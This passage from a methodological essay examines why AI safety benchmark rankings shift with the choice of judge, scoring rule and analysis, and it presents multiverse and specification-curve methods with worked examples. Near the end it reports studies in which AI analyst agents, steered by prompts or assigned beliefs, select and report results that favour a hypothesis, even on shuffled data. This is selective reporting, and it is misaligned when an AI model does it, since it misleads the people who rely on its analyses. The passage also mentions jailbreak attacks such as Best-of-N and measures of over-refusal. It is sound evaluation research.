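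The models in the middle of the ranking changed places. WiroAI-Finance moved across nine places, and two other models that developers had adapted to finance or medicine moved across six. Some of this movement may be chance, since each set of prompts is also a new sample. But a developer choosing between several adapted versions of one model is usually comparing models in this middle range.

Khan and Hadfield-Menell then asked whether a category such as privacy means the same thing in different benchmarks. They used a test that psychologists devised in 1959 for personality measures. If two benchmarks measure the same thing under privacy, their privacy rankings should agree, and more closely than one benchmark's privacy ranking agrees with its own ranking for another category, such as fraud. The table gives average rank correlations for six of the ten categories.

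| Category | Same category, different benchmarks | Different categories, same benchmark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adult content | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Fraud and deception | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Malware | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.39 | 0.72 |
| Political campaigning | 0.37 | 0.76 |
| Privacy | 0.29 | 0.69 |

Four categories passed the test and three others failed it, all by margins too small to matter much. The large drop in the last three rows matters more, because it means that one model may protect privacy better than another on one benchmark but not on the next.

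The prompts that most divided the scorers help to explain why. One kind asks how surveillance cameras could reveal private information, and some scorers flag any substantive explanation while others flag only step-by-step help. The researchers also matched categories by name, so the privacy categories of two benchmarks may contain different kinds of request. The weak result for harassment is another reason not to read much into Zhang's swing of zero.

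### Responses that are neither safe nor harmful

Some judges have a third label for responses that neither help nor clearly refuse. HELM Safety's scoring gives 1 point for a safe response, 0 for a harmful one and 0.5 for an ambiguous one. This works well if few responses are ambiguous. But suppose model A gives 50% safe, 20% harmful and 30% ambiguous responses, while model B gives 30% safe, 5% harmful and 65% ambiguous ones. Model A then scores 0.65 and model B 0.625, so A ranks higher even though it gives four times as many harmful responses.

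| Treatment of ambiguous responses | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Half a point | 65.0 | 62.5 |
| Count as safe | 80 | 95 |
| Count as harmful | 50 | 30 |
| Leave out | 71 | 86 |

Model A is safer under two of these rules and model B under the other two, although nobody has changed a single label.

Shaik, Li and Luo (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, found this problem in 26 small open models with up to 4 billion parameters. They recomputed the rankings under six treatments, the four above plus scores of 0.25 and 0.75. For 16 of the models, they also compared two judges, GPT-4o and a Llama model. On HarmBench, GPT-4o labelled 55% of these models' responses ambiguous, and the average model's rank varied by 7.4 places across the treatments. With the Llama judge, it varied by 4.5 places. On Simple Safety Tests, a set of 100 short, obviously dangerous requests, GPT-4o labelled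 only 6% of responses ambiguous, and the average model's rank varied by less than one place.

The two judges gave the same label to 75% of the HarmBench responses. They gave opposite labels, one safe and the other harmful, to only 4%. Most of their disagreements involved the ambiguous label.

Ambiguous labels were more common for models not trained to follow instructions, and for answers that strayed from the request or lacked fluency. The ranking therefore depends partly on how well a model writes. Shaik and colleagues suggest multiplying each score by the share of responses with a clear label. This makes the problem visible, but it also makes a model that produces harmless nonsense look less safe.

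How evaluators score a meaningless answer should depend on the claim they are testing. Such an answer counts as safe if the claim is about harmful text reaching users, but it does not count as a refusal if the claim is about whether a model reliably refuses. Evaluators who publish the separate shares of harmful answers, refusals and meaningless answers let readers apply either rule.

### Rankings that held

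In *KSAFE-MM*, Kim, An and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on Korean requests that combine text and images. They used two judges, GPT-5 nano and Qwen3-235B, and counted an attack as successful if either judge called the response harmful. They also tried using each judge alone and requiring both to agree. On the requests about Korean culture and history, the average success rate was 30.9% when one judge was enough and 13.8% when both had to agree. The most and least vulnerable models were the same under all four rules.

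The order in between was less stable than Kim and colleagues suggest by calling it "highly stable". On the culture-specific requests, Kendall's tau between the main ranking and the others was 0.79 to 0.85. On the general requests, it was 0.94 when GPT-5 nano was the only judge, but only 0.52 when Qwen3-235B was the only judge, and also when both judges had to agree. With 12 models, a tau of 0.52 means that about 16 of the 66 pairs changed order. Eight of the models had success rates within 10 points of each other on these requests, so small differences between judges were enough to reorder them. The main ranking also uses both judges' labels, so some agreement with each single-judge ranking is built in.

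Changing the judge moved the scores in *EmbodiSafety* by at most 1.5 points, including on longer tasks with several images. The judges had less room to disagree because a simple comparison with a reference answer decided whether the model had chosen the right type of response, such as refusing or asking a question. The judge then assessed only the explanation and the proposed action, using the reference answer and a list of criteria. This comparison of judges covered only five models, and the best and worst scored far from the rest.

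An evaluator can also run the same judge several times. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) did this for rankings of answer quality in ordinary chat. Four judges each compared ten models' answers with a fixed baseline ten times, with the sampling temperature at zero. On one benchmark of 500 prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro's individual verdicts changed about 5% of the time. Its ranking hardly changed, and the groups of top models were identical in all ten runs, because random changes in single verdicts largely cancel out over hundreds of prompts.

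Claude Haiku 4.5 changed only 0.13% of its verdicts, while two versions of Claude Sonnet were noisy enough that the top three or top five in their rankings changed in about half of the comparisons between runs.

Running the same judge repeatedly cannot reveal a preference it shows in every run. Ayyagari listed 15 pairs of models in which one should be better, for example because it is a newer version. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, 12 of these expectations held in every run, but only eight held under every judge that evaluated them. A stable result from one judge is therefore weak evidence that another judge would agree.

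In all these studies, the ranking was most stable where the gaps between models were large relative to the interaction. In Zhang's study, DeepSeek V3 led the next model by at least 5 points under every wording. A 2-point gap in a table with a single judge doesn't provide that margin.

### What more prompts can fix

More prompts do not reduce the effect of the judge. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, worked out the consequences for leaderboards of AI agents. These leaderboards measure ability, not safety, and the choice that matters most on them is the scaffold. The mathematics is the same with judges in place of scaffolds:

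reliability = M / (M + P/n + J/k + R/(nk)).

M is the variance of the lasting differences between models, P is the variance of the interaction between models and prompts, J is the variance of the interaction between models and judges, and R is the remaining variance. The evaluator uses n prompts and k judges. A reliability of 1 would mean that observed scores differ only because of lasting differences between models. The judges' general strictness does not appear in the formula because it shifts every model's score equally.

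As n grows, P/n and R/(nk) shrink towards zero but J/k stays the same, so the reliability cannot exceed M / (M + J/k) even with unlimited prompts. In Zhang's study, M is about 77 (8.8²) and J about 13 (3.6²), so the limit is roughly 0.85 with one wording. Averaging the scores from four wordings would raise it to 0.96, assuming the wordings are a fair sample of the reasonable ones.

Hardy and colleagues estimated the reliability of model rankings on nine benchmarks at between 0.15 and 0.84. Adding infinitely many similar tasks would have raised reliability by at most 0.10. On Online-Mind2Web, a test of using websites, it would have risen only from 0.148 to 0.153. These estimates are very uncertain because most of the benchmarks had only two or three scaffolds, but the formula for reliability does imply that adding tasks can raise it only up to a limit.

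A ranking's reliability also depends on what it is used to claim. When the researchers ranked complete systems, treating each model-scaffold pair as a separate product, reliability was at least 0.93 on every benchmark. Likewise, a safety ranking can reliably reflect one judge's labels without reliably reflecting harm.

Spreading the same number of tasks over more benchmarks helps support a general claim. Hardy and colleagues project that moving from one benchmark to nine, without adding tasks, would raise reliability from 0.44 to 0.75. A safety evaluator could do the same to support a claim that a model is safer in general. The other benchmarks would not help if her claim concerns only the fraud prompts of one benchmark.

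### Finding out which judge is right

When two reasonable judges disagree, the measure is under-specified. Under the same written definition of harm, DeepSeek V3's rate was 13% with one judge and 37% with the other, so the definition did not settle enough cases. This disagreement does not show that both figures are wrong. It also does not show which is closer to the truth, as Zhang, who had no human labels, acknowledges.

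Agreement between judges does not prove that they are accurate either. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) compared four automated judges with human labels on responses to attacks, whereas developers usually validate a judge on ordinary responses. On a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the judges were on average only slightly better than chance.

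This result applies to difficult cases. People labelled only responses that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful, which left out the many obvious refusals that any judge would get right. By the paper's counts, people agreed that the response was harmful in 1,437 of 6,642 cases, or 22%. (The paper prints the percentages for harmful and harmless the wrong way round.)

The judges often made the same mistakes. For several requests they were almost unanimous and consistently contradicted the human labels. One judge was right 54% of the time overall, but only 17% of the time on responses that the other three all got wrong. A majority vote among such judges repeats their shared errors.

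These errors can also change which attack looks strongest. Best-of-N, an attack that tries up to 10,000 variations of a request, gives the judge many chances to mark a harmless response as harmful. In one of the comparisons by Schwinn and colleagues, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before correction for false positives and the lowest afterwards.

Human labels can settle which judge is closer to a stated definition. Evaluators only need to label the responses on which the judges disagree, because the others don't affect the difference between the judges' rates. In Zhang's study, the gaps between each model's highest and lowest rates add up to about 320 of the 2,400 responses, so people would need to label at least that many to decide between the extremes.

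The evaluator also needs a random sample of the responses on which the judges agreed, because the judges may have made the same errors. The sample must include responses that no judge flagged. Schwinn and colleagues' labels can be used to count StrongREJECT's false alarms, but not the harmful responses it missed. With both kinds of sample, the evaluator can estimate each judge's error rates on each model and correct the scores with the formula given earlier.

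Human labellers need a precise definition too. Schwinn and colleagues told theirs to count a response as harmful if the model was trying to comply, even if the instructions it gave would not work. A judge that looks for usable detail would then be marked wrong for correctly applying a different definition. Clear criteria seem to help labellers agree. In *EmbodiSafety*, two experts with a reference answer and a list of checks agreed on 99% of responses. When three researchers rated whether a sample of items from *KSAFE-MM* was harmful, they agreed only 74% of the time. The comparison is loose because the tasks were different.

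If labellers often disagree, the evaluator should first read the disputed responses and make the definition more precise. Some disputes will remain because they are about what the claim covers, such as whether a general explanation of how burglars choose a house counts as help. For these, she can report the ranking under both readings.

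## Running a multiverse or specification curve analysis

In a multiverse analysis, the evaluator lists the defensible options for each analytic choice, runs the analysis under every combination and reports all the results. Each combination is called a specification. Testing combinations matters because a conclusion can hold when any single choice changes, such as which judge is used, and still fail when two choices change together.

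*Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* (Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues, 2016) gave multiverse analysis its name. It reanalysed a study that reported that fertility lowers religiosity in single women and raises it in women with partners (p = 0.012). The study's researchers had to decide which days of the menstrual cycle count as fertile, who counts as single and whom to exclude. Steegen and colleagues built 120 versions of the dataset by varying these choices, taking alternatives from the same researchers' other papers where possible. Only seven versions gave a significant result.

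Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015), in *Specification Curve*, proposed a method similar to multiverse analysis, which they later published as *Specification curve analysis* (2020). Their main example is a claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people because the public takes them less seriously. Critics had published four letters, each arguing for a different analysis. Simonsohn and colleagues ran 1,728 analyses. The estimated effect of a feminine name ranged from one fewer death to 12 more. Most estimates had the predicted sign, but only 37 were statistically significant in that direction.

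In their multiverse analysis, Steegen and colleagues varied only how researchers prepare the data, displayed the p-values, and chose not to reduce them to one conclusion. In specification curve analysis, Simonsohn and colleagues also varied the statistical model. They sorted the estimates by size, showed the choices behind each one, and tested the whole set against the hypothesis of no effect. *Multicurious* (Short, Breznau and colleagues, 2026), a guide for several disciplines, uses "multiverse analysis" for both methods.

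### The procedure

1. State the claim as an estimand.
2. List the choices that lead from the raw responses to the result, with the reasonable options for each.
3. Keep only the options that estimate the quantity in the claim.
4. Cross the options, and remove combinations that contradict each other. Steegen and colleagues removed 60 of 180 for this reason.
5. Run every remaining specification, or a random sample if there are too many.
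6. Plot the estimates from smallest to largest, with the options behind each one marked underneath. This plot is the specification curve.
7. Find out which choices, alone or together, move the result.
8. Shuffle the data so that no real difference remains, run all the specifications again, and repeat this many times. Compare the real curve with the shuffled ones.

The third step needs the most judgment. Short and colleagues distinguish defensible options, which a researcher could justify to reviewers as the only analysis in the paper, from equivalent options, which a researcher can treat as interchangeable. A one-response rate and an any-of-50 rate are both defensible, but they answer different questions and belong in separate analyses. *Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis* (2026) formally requires the analyses in a multiverse to have a common target, or at least comparable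 ones. Simonsohn and colleagues add that specifications should be statistically valid and not duplicate one another.

An evaluator can preregister the whole list of specifications. Preregistering only one commits her to whatever conclusion it gives, while a preregistered curve also shows which analytic choices the conclusion depends on.

### Twelve estimates of one difference

Suppose a team sends 300 fraud requests and 100 privacy requests to models A and B, once each. It wants to estimate B's harmful-response rate minus A's, and sees no strong reason to prefer one option over another for three choices:

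- Two language models could serve as the judge, both with the same written definition of harm.
- The team could keep every prompt, drop 50 fraud prompts that nearly duplicate others, or drop 20 prompts (ten per category) on which a technical fault forced a retry. Each rule drops a prompt for both models.
- The average could give equal weight to each prompt or to each category.

This gives 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 specifications. The table sorts the estimates by size, as a specification curve does. A positive number means that B gave more harmful responses.

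| Difference (points) | Judge | Prompts dropped | Equal weight for each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −1.0 | 2 | None | Category |
| −0.8 | 2 | Near-duplicates | Category |
| −0.2 | 2 | Retries | Category |
| 1.0 | 1 | None | Category |
| 1.1 | 1 | Near-duplicates | Category |
| 1.4 | 2 | Near-duplicates | Prompt |
| 1.5 | 1 | Retries | Category |
| 1.5 | 2 | None | Prompt |
| 2.1 | 2 | Retries | Prompt |
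| 2.9 | 1 | Near-duplicates | Prompt |
| 3.0 | 1 | None | Prompt |
| 3.4 | 1 | Retries | Prompt |

B looks worse in nine of the 12 specifications. The averaging rule matters most. Weighting prompts equally gives a mean estimate of 2.4 points, while weighting categories equally gives 0.3. Changing the judge moves the mean by 1.6 points, and changing the exclusion rule moves it by at most 0.6.

All three negative estimates combine Judge 2 with equal weight for categories. A team that started from the estimate of 3.0 and checked one choice at a time would miss them. Switching only the judge gives 1.5 and switching only the averaging rule gives 1.0, so B still looks worse both times, but switching both gives −1.0.

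The category results explain the reversal. With no prompts dropped, Judge 1 puts B 5 points above A on fraud and 3 points below it on privacy. Judge 2 puts B 4 points above A on fraud and 6 points below it on privacy. Weighting prompts equally makes fraud count three times as much as privacy, only because the team wrote three times as many fraud prompts. The weights are part of the claim, and the team should have settled them in the first step. It can now report the two categories separately or draw one curve for each weighting.

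For the last step, the team flips a coin for each prompt to decide whether to swap A's and B's responses, along with both judges' labels. Shuffling preserves each prompt's difficulty and the agreement between the judges, but any remaining difference between the models is due to chance. The team repeats the shuffle a few thousand times, recomputing all 12 estimates each time.

The real estimates average 1.3 points. If the models' results differ under each judge on about 25 fraud prompts and 10 privacy prompts, roughly 40% of the shuffled datasets will have an average at least that far from zero. The data therefore don't show an overall difference. But the largest estimate, 3.4 points, comes from 24 prompts that only B failed and 11 that only A failed, and an exact paired test gives p = 0.04. A team that ran only this specification could have announced that A was safer.

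Simonsohn and colleagues shuffle the hurricanes' names in the same way. They point out that the test of the whole curve keeps its 5% false-positive rate even if some specifications rest on false statistical assumptions. Like the corrections for multiple tests, the curve test does not protect against a judge that mistakes one model's harmless style for harm, because shuffling removes that error, along with any real difference, from the data used for comparison.

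### One option that changes the question

Someone on the team now proposes a fourth exclusion rule, dropping refusals because they contain nothing to judge. Model A answers only 55 of the 400 requests, and B answers 112. Under Judge 1, 33 of A's 55 answers are harmful (60%), compared with 45 of B's 112 (40%). B now looks 20 points safer, although it gave 12 more harmful responses.

The rule adds four specifications, with estimates of −15.5, −19.8, −20.6 and −24.2. The mean estimate falls from 1.3 to −4.0, and the share of positive estimates falls from 75% to 56%. The exclusion rule, which hardly mattered before, becomes the most influential choice. A reader who saw only a histogram might conclude that the comparison was hopelessly unstable.

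The four numbers are arithmetically correct, but they estimate how often a model's answers are harmful when it doesn't refuse, which penalises a model for refusing requests it would have answered harmlessly. The team can't find this fault by looking at the spread of the estimates, so it has to compare each option with the claim, preferably before seeing any results.

### Applications to AI systems

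Simson and colleagues applied multiverse analysis to algorithmic fairness in *One Model Many Scores* (2023). In their case study on predicting public health care coverage for vulnerable groups, the same model received very different fairness scores depending only on how they evaluated it. A developer could therefore make a discriminatory model look fair without changing it. They propose publishing the full set of scores to expose such "fairness hacking".

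Vaccaro's simulation tested whether language models show anchoring, the tendency of an initial number to pull later estimates towards it. She crossed nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and a plausible answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers, for a total of 2,430 specifications. On her index, zero means no anchoring and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The results ranged from below zero, where estimates move away from the anchor, to above 1. Depending on the specifications chosen, a researcher could report human-like anchoring, no anchoring or reversed anchoring, and could present three models that agree as a robustness check.

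Vaccaro offers this as an illustration and makes no claim about whether the effect is real. Much of the spread may reflect differences between the nine models rather than analytic uncertainty. The rule for outliers is an arbitrary choice, but changing the model changes the quantity being measured, so if one model shows anchoring and another doesn't, that is a finding about the models. A separate curve for each model would show how much the answer depends on the researcher's choices.

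Crainic, Yee and Koh, in *The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice*, studied language models that stand in for survey respondents. Their 2,592-cell grid covers six models and three questions from a 2024 US election survey, and varies the persona, question framing, system instructions, temperature and number of examples. The gap between simulated Republicans and Democrats kept its direction in 95% of specifications on two questions and 83% on the third. The threshold from shuffled data was about 49%. On gun control, question framing explained 16% of the variance and the choice of model 6.5%. On the other two questions, the choice of model mattered most.

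The direction of the gap was robust, but on the well-posed questions the simulated gap was 1.7 to 2.2 times as large as the gap among real respondents. A multiverse can't reveal an error that all its specifications share, and Crainic and colleagues found this one only because they had real survey data for comparison. In a safety evaluation, human labels can provide that comparison.

### A grid of 612 benchmark scores

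*SafetyRepro* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) applied the idea to comparisons between models. It tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on five benchmarks covering truthfulness, social bias, hate speech and excessive refusal. It varied the prompt template, sampling randomness, number of worked examples and scoring method. This produced 612 scores, with 48 configurations per model on four benchmarks and 12 on the fifth.

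For each pair of models, they counted the configurations in which A scored higher (N₊) and those in which B did (N₋). Their measure of disagreement is

flip rate = min(N₊, N₋) / number of configurations.

A rate of zero means no configuration reverses another, and 50% means an even split. Every benchmark had at least one pair with a rate of 25% or more. On XSTest, which measures whether models refuse harmless requests, all six possible rankings of the three models appeared.

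The two scoring methods measure different things. One extracts an answer from the text a model writes, and the other compares the probabilities the model assigns to fixed answers. Li and colleagues therefore also calculated the highest flip rate within each method.

| Benchmark | Both methods | Written answers only | Probabilities only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TruthfulQA | 48% | 36% | 0% |
| BBQ | 44% | 25% | 8% |
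| ToxiGen | 35% | 36% | 42% |
| XSTest | 29% | 36% | 17% |

On TruthfulQA and BBQ, part of the instability came from mixing probabilities with written answers. On TruthfulQA, the models ranked in the same order in all 12 configurations that used probabilities. On ToxiGen and XSTest, the configurations with written answers disagreed with each other at least as much as those in the full grid. The columns don't isolate the effect of the measure, because the configurations with written answers also include random sampling and the others do not.

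The flip rate counts a lead of any size, so a difference of one question can reverse the order of a pair. On ToxiGen, the three models' average scores lie within 5.4 points of each other, and a score of 80% on 295 questions has a standard error of 2.3 points. Many of the reversals could be between models that the benchmark can barely separate. The results show that these small open models have no stable order on these tests. They provide little evidence about models whose scores are far apart, and Li and colleagues did not test resistance to attacks.

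They also propose a disclosure card, called GRID, to accompany each published score. The card records:

- the exact setting of every choice, and the score under those settings
- the lowest, average and highest scores across a named set of alternatives
- how often the model's pass or fail verdict changes at an externally chosen threshold
- how stable the model's rank is against a declared list of rivals
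- what the evaluators did not vary

A reader with such a card could see whether a published lead was larger than the spread across configurations. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could still game the card by choosing which alternatives to include, and say that when it is used in governance, someone other than the claimant should control it.

### Why "80% agree" is not a probability

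The 12-specification example does not imply a 75% chance that B is less safe. Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman, in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, call that interpretation an "illusion of probability", a term they take from a survey of how researchers plot multiverses. The specifications are not a random sample of possible analyses, some may be more appropriate than others, and they all reuse the same data.

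The share also depends on how finely the evaluator divides each choice. Suppose the team replaces Judge 1 with three versions that have nearly identical instructions and give about the same results. Now 21 of 24 specifications, or 88%, favor A. If the team does this with Judge 2 instead, the share is 15 of 24, or 63%, though neither change adds any information about the models.

One alternative is to treat every result from a justified specification as possible, however rare it is. In the example, the estimate would then lie anywhere from −1.0 to 3.4 points, before allowing for sampling error. Rohrer and colleagues consider this reading sounder but note that it is unattractive to researchers who want a positive finding. It also requires every specification to be justified, because a single bad one can widen the range by any amount.

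A dispute over one very large multiverse is mainly about bad specifications. Ganslmeier and Vlandas (2025) ran 3.6 billion specifications on topics in political science, counted the significant results in each direction, and concluded that findings in the field were not robust. Auspurg (2025) replied that many of the specifications were unjustified, for example because they violated regression assumptions. Once she defined a clear estimand and removed the unjustified specifications, the results became more stable.

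Linde, Sun and Chan (2026), in *IPMAN*, describe this as a conflict between two ways of reading a multiverse. In an estimate-centred reading, researchers treat the distribution of results as meaningful by itself, as Ganslmeier and Vlandas did when they counted significant results. In a specification-centred reading, they examine which choices lead to which results. Ganslmeier and Vlandas said in their rejoinder that their method lets researchers identify the assumptions that matter most, which is closer to a specification-centred reading. According to a review that Linde and colleagues cite, about a quarter of published multiverse analyses are estimate-centred.

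The second reading is much safer for a safety evaluation. Splitting a judge into near-identical wordings would change the statement "nine of 12 specifications favor A" but not the statement "among these options, the order reverses only when Judge 2 labels the responses and both categories count equally", although a new kind of option could add other reversals. The team can also use the second statement to decide what to examine next. Linde and colleagues argue that the usual plots make this reading difficult, because a density plot omits the choices and a specification curve becomes illegible with more than a few of them. They propose a decision tree that shows only the most influential choices and their combinations.

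Removing bad specifications can change the conclusion in either direction. *A Multiverse of Good and Bad Controls* (2026) re-examined three well-known multiverses, keeping only the specifications that followed from stated causal assumptions. One result still looked fragile, another's instability came from specifications that the assumptions did not permit, and the third no longer looked fragile.

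### The list of options is also a choice

Researchers still have to choose which analyses to include in a multiverse, and those choices can change the result. Rohrer and colleagues give the example of two specification curves on teenagers' well-being and digital technology that used the same three datasets. Orben and Przybylski (2019) concluded that any association was small. Twenge and colleagues (2022) disputed some of their choices, looked at girls and social media in particular, and found a substantial negative association. Part of this disagreement is about the estimand, since technology use by adolescents and social media use by girls are different subjects.

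*Crowdsourcing multiverse analyses* proposes asking many researchers for analytic options, which makes it harder for one team to add or omit paths selectively. Steegen and colleagues took their options from earlier papers, and preregistration fixes the list before anyone knows how it affects the results. These safeguards help, but they can't ensure that the list is complete or that its options share an estimand. SCORE's independent analysts each chose their own analysis instead of working from a common list, which leaves the estimand even less controlled.

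How much this matters depends on the purpose of the analysis. Rohrer and colleagues describe three uses: criticising a published result, persuading readers that a result is solid, and working out the answer. For criticism, a multiverse only has to show what the researchers could plausibly have done. It can include different estimands if the researchers might have switched between them. Unlike corrections for multiple tests, it doesn't require a record of which analyses they ran.

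The other two uses are harder to justify. Hundreds of analyses look impressive, and few critics will do the work of checking each one. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026), which recommends multiverse analysis for computational social science, warns that the method can create an impression of "invulnerability and finality". Rohrer and colleagues compare the multiverse to the standard error formula √(p(1 − p)/n), which leaves out many sources of error but is still a useful baseline. They conclude that the multiverse is valuable as long as people don't take it too seriously.

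The same asymmetry applies to model comparisons. If even one justified specification reverses the order of the models, the claim as stated does not settle which model is safer, whereas agreement among a hundred specifications shows only that the listed choices don't change the order.

### What AI analysts change

Human studies of analytic choice take a lot of labor. One study in finance took 343 researchers a total of about 27 person-years. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) ran a similar design with 150 AI agents for $1,558 in about 25 hours. The agents' estimates also differed, often because of a single choice. For trading volume, the choice between counting dollars and counting shares explained 95% of the variance. Written reviews by other agents hardly reduced the disagreement. Showing the agents the five top-rated reports reduced it sharply, but mostly because the agents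 imitated those reports.

Gao and Xiao then built a system that runs a multiverse on a published paper. One agent lists the choices, another rejects invalid options before the system computes any estimates, a third runs the remaining specifications, and a fourth checks the work. They applied it to ten papers from a management journal, for tens of dollars each, and obtained 1,755 estimates. In two papers, no valid specification gave a significant result in the published direction. Five of the ten included a claim of robustness that the paper's own data did not support.

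These verdicts depend on the agent that judged validity. In three papers it rejected the paper's own main choice, and a human expert might disagree with the agent. But judging validity before seeing the results is a good model for safety evaluations, because the agent can't favor options that produce a particular winner.

When analyses take little effort to run, it is also easier to search for a wanted result. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) gave AI agents one of three datasets, a hypothesis and a fixed estimand, and varied their instructions from sceptical to openly encouraging a search for support. Another AI system audited all 4,946 runs and passed 67%. The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between the most sceptical and most encouraging instructions, and the difference persisted among runs that passed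 the audit. The audit caught some of the problem, rejecting 57% of runs with the most encouraging instructions and 23% of those with neutral ones.

In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) told each AI agent that it held a certain belief, for example that immigration weakens support for the welfare state. They instructed it to analyse the data rigorously, without asking for a particular result. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models over ten rounds and chose one to report. Agents with opposing beliefs reported diverging results on all four questions tested, and on immigration they did so even after the researchers had shuffled the data to remove any real effect. An AI reviewer found no major error in 137 of the 160 reports, and a majority of human reviewers passed 31 of a sample of 40. Each analysis took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68.

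*Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) found a weaker effect. Adding a stated belief to the prompt barely changed the agents' estimates, but it reversed one agent's written verdicts, partly because that agent planned its decision rule less explicitly. With another agent, the share of significant positive results fell from 15.8% to 5.0%, even though the prompt favored such results. The studies may differ because of how much the agents searched. In Miao and colleagues' experiment, agents with opposing beliefs got nearly identical results in the first round, and the gap grew as they kept exploring.

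A safety team that uses an agent to score and analyse a grid faces the same risk if the prompt mentions which model the team expects to win. The final report may look flawless, so a reviewer needs the prompts and the log of every specification the agent tried. Bertran and colleagues want researchers to disclose the prompts as they disclose code and data.

Miao and colleagues also propose measuring how selective a reported result is. Their "m-value" is the probability that another plausible analysis of the same data would give a claim at least as extreme, which they estimate by having agents run many analyses. Of the analyses that human teams had reported in an earlier study of immigration, 13.5% fell in the most extreme 5% of the distribution of agents' results. The teams may have selected striking results, or the agents may have chosen from a narrower range of methods than people do, as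 Gao and Xiao found in their own pilot. In the second case, an unusual but sound human analysis would look extreme. Because an m-value compares a result with those of a particular set of agents, a different set could give a different value.
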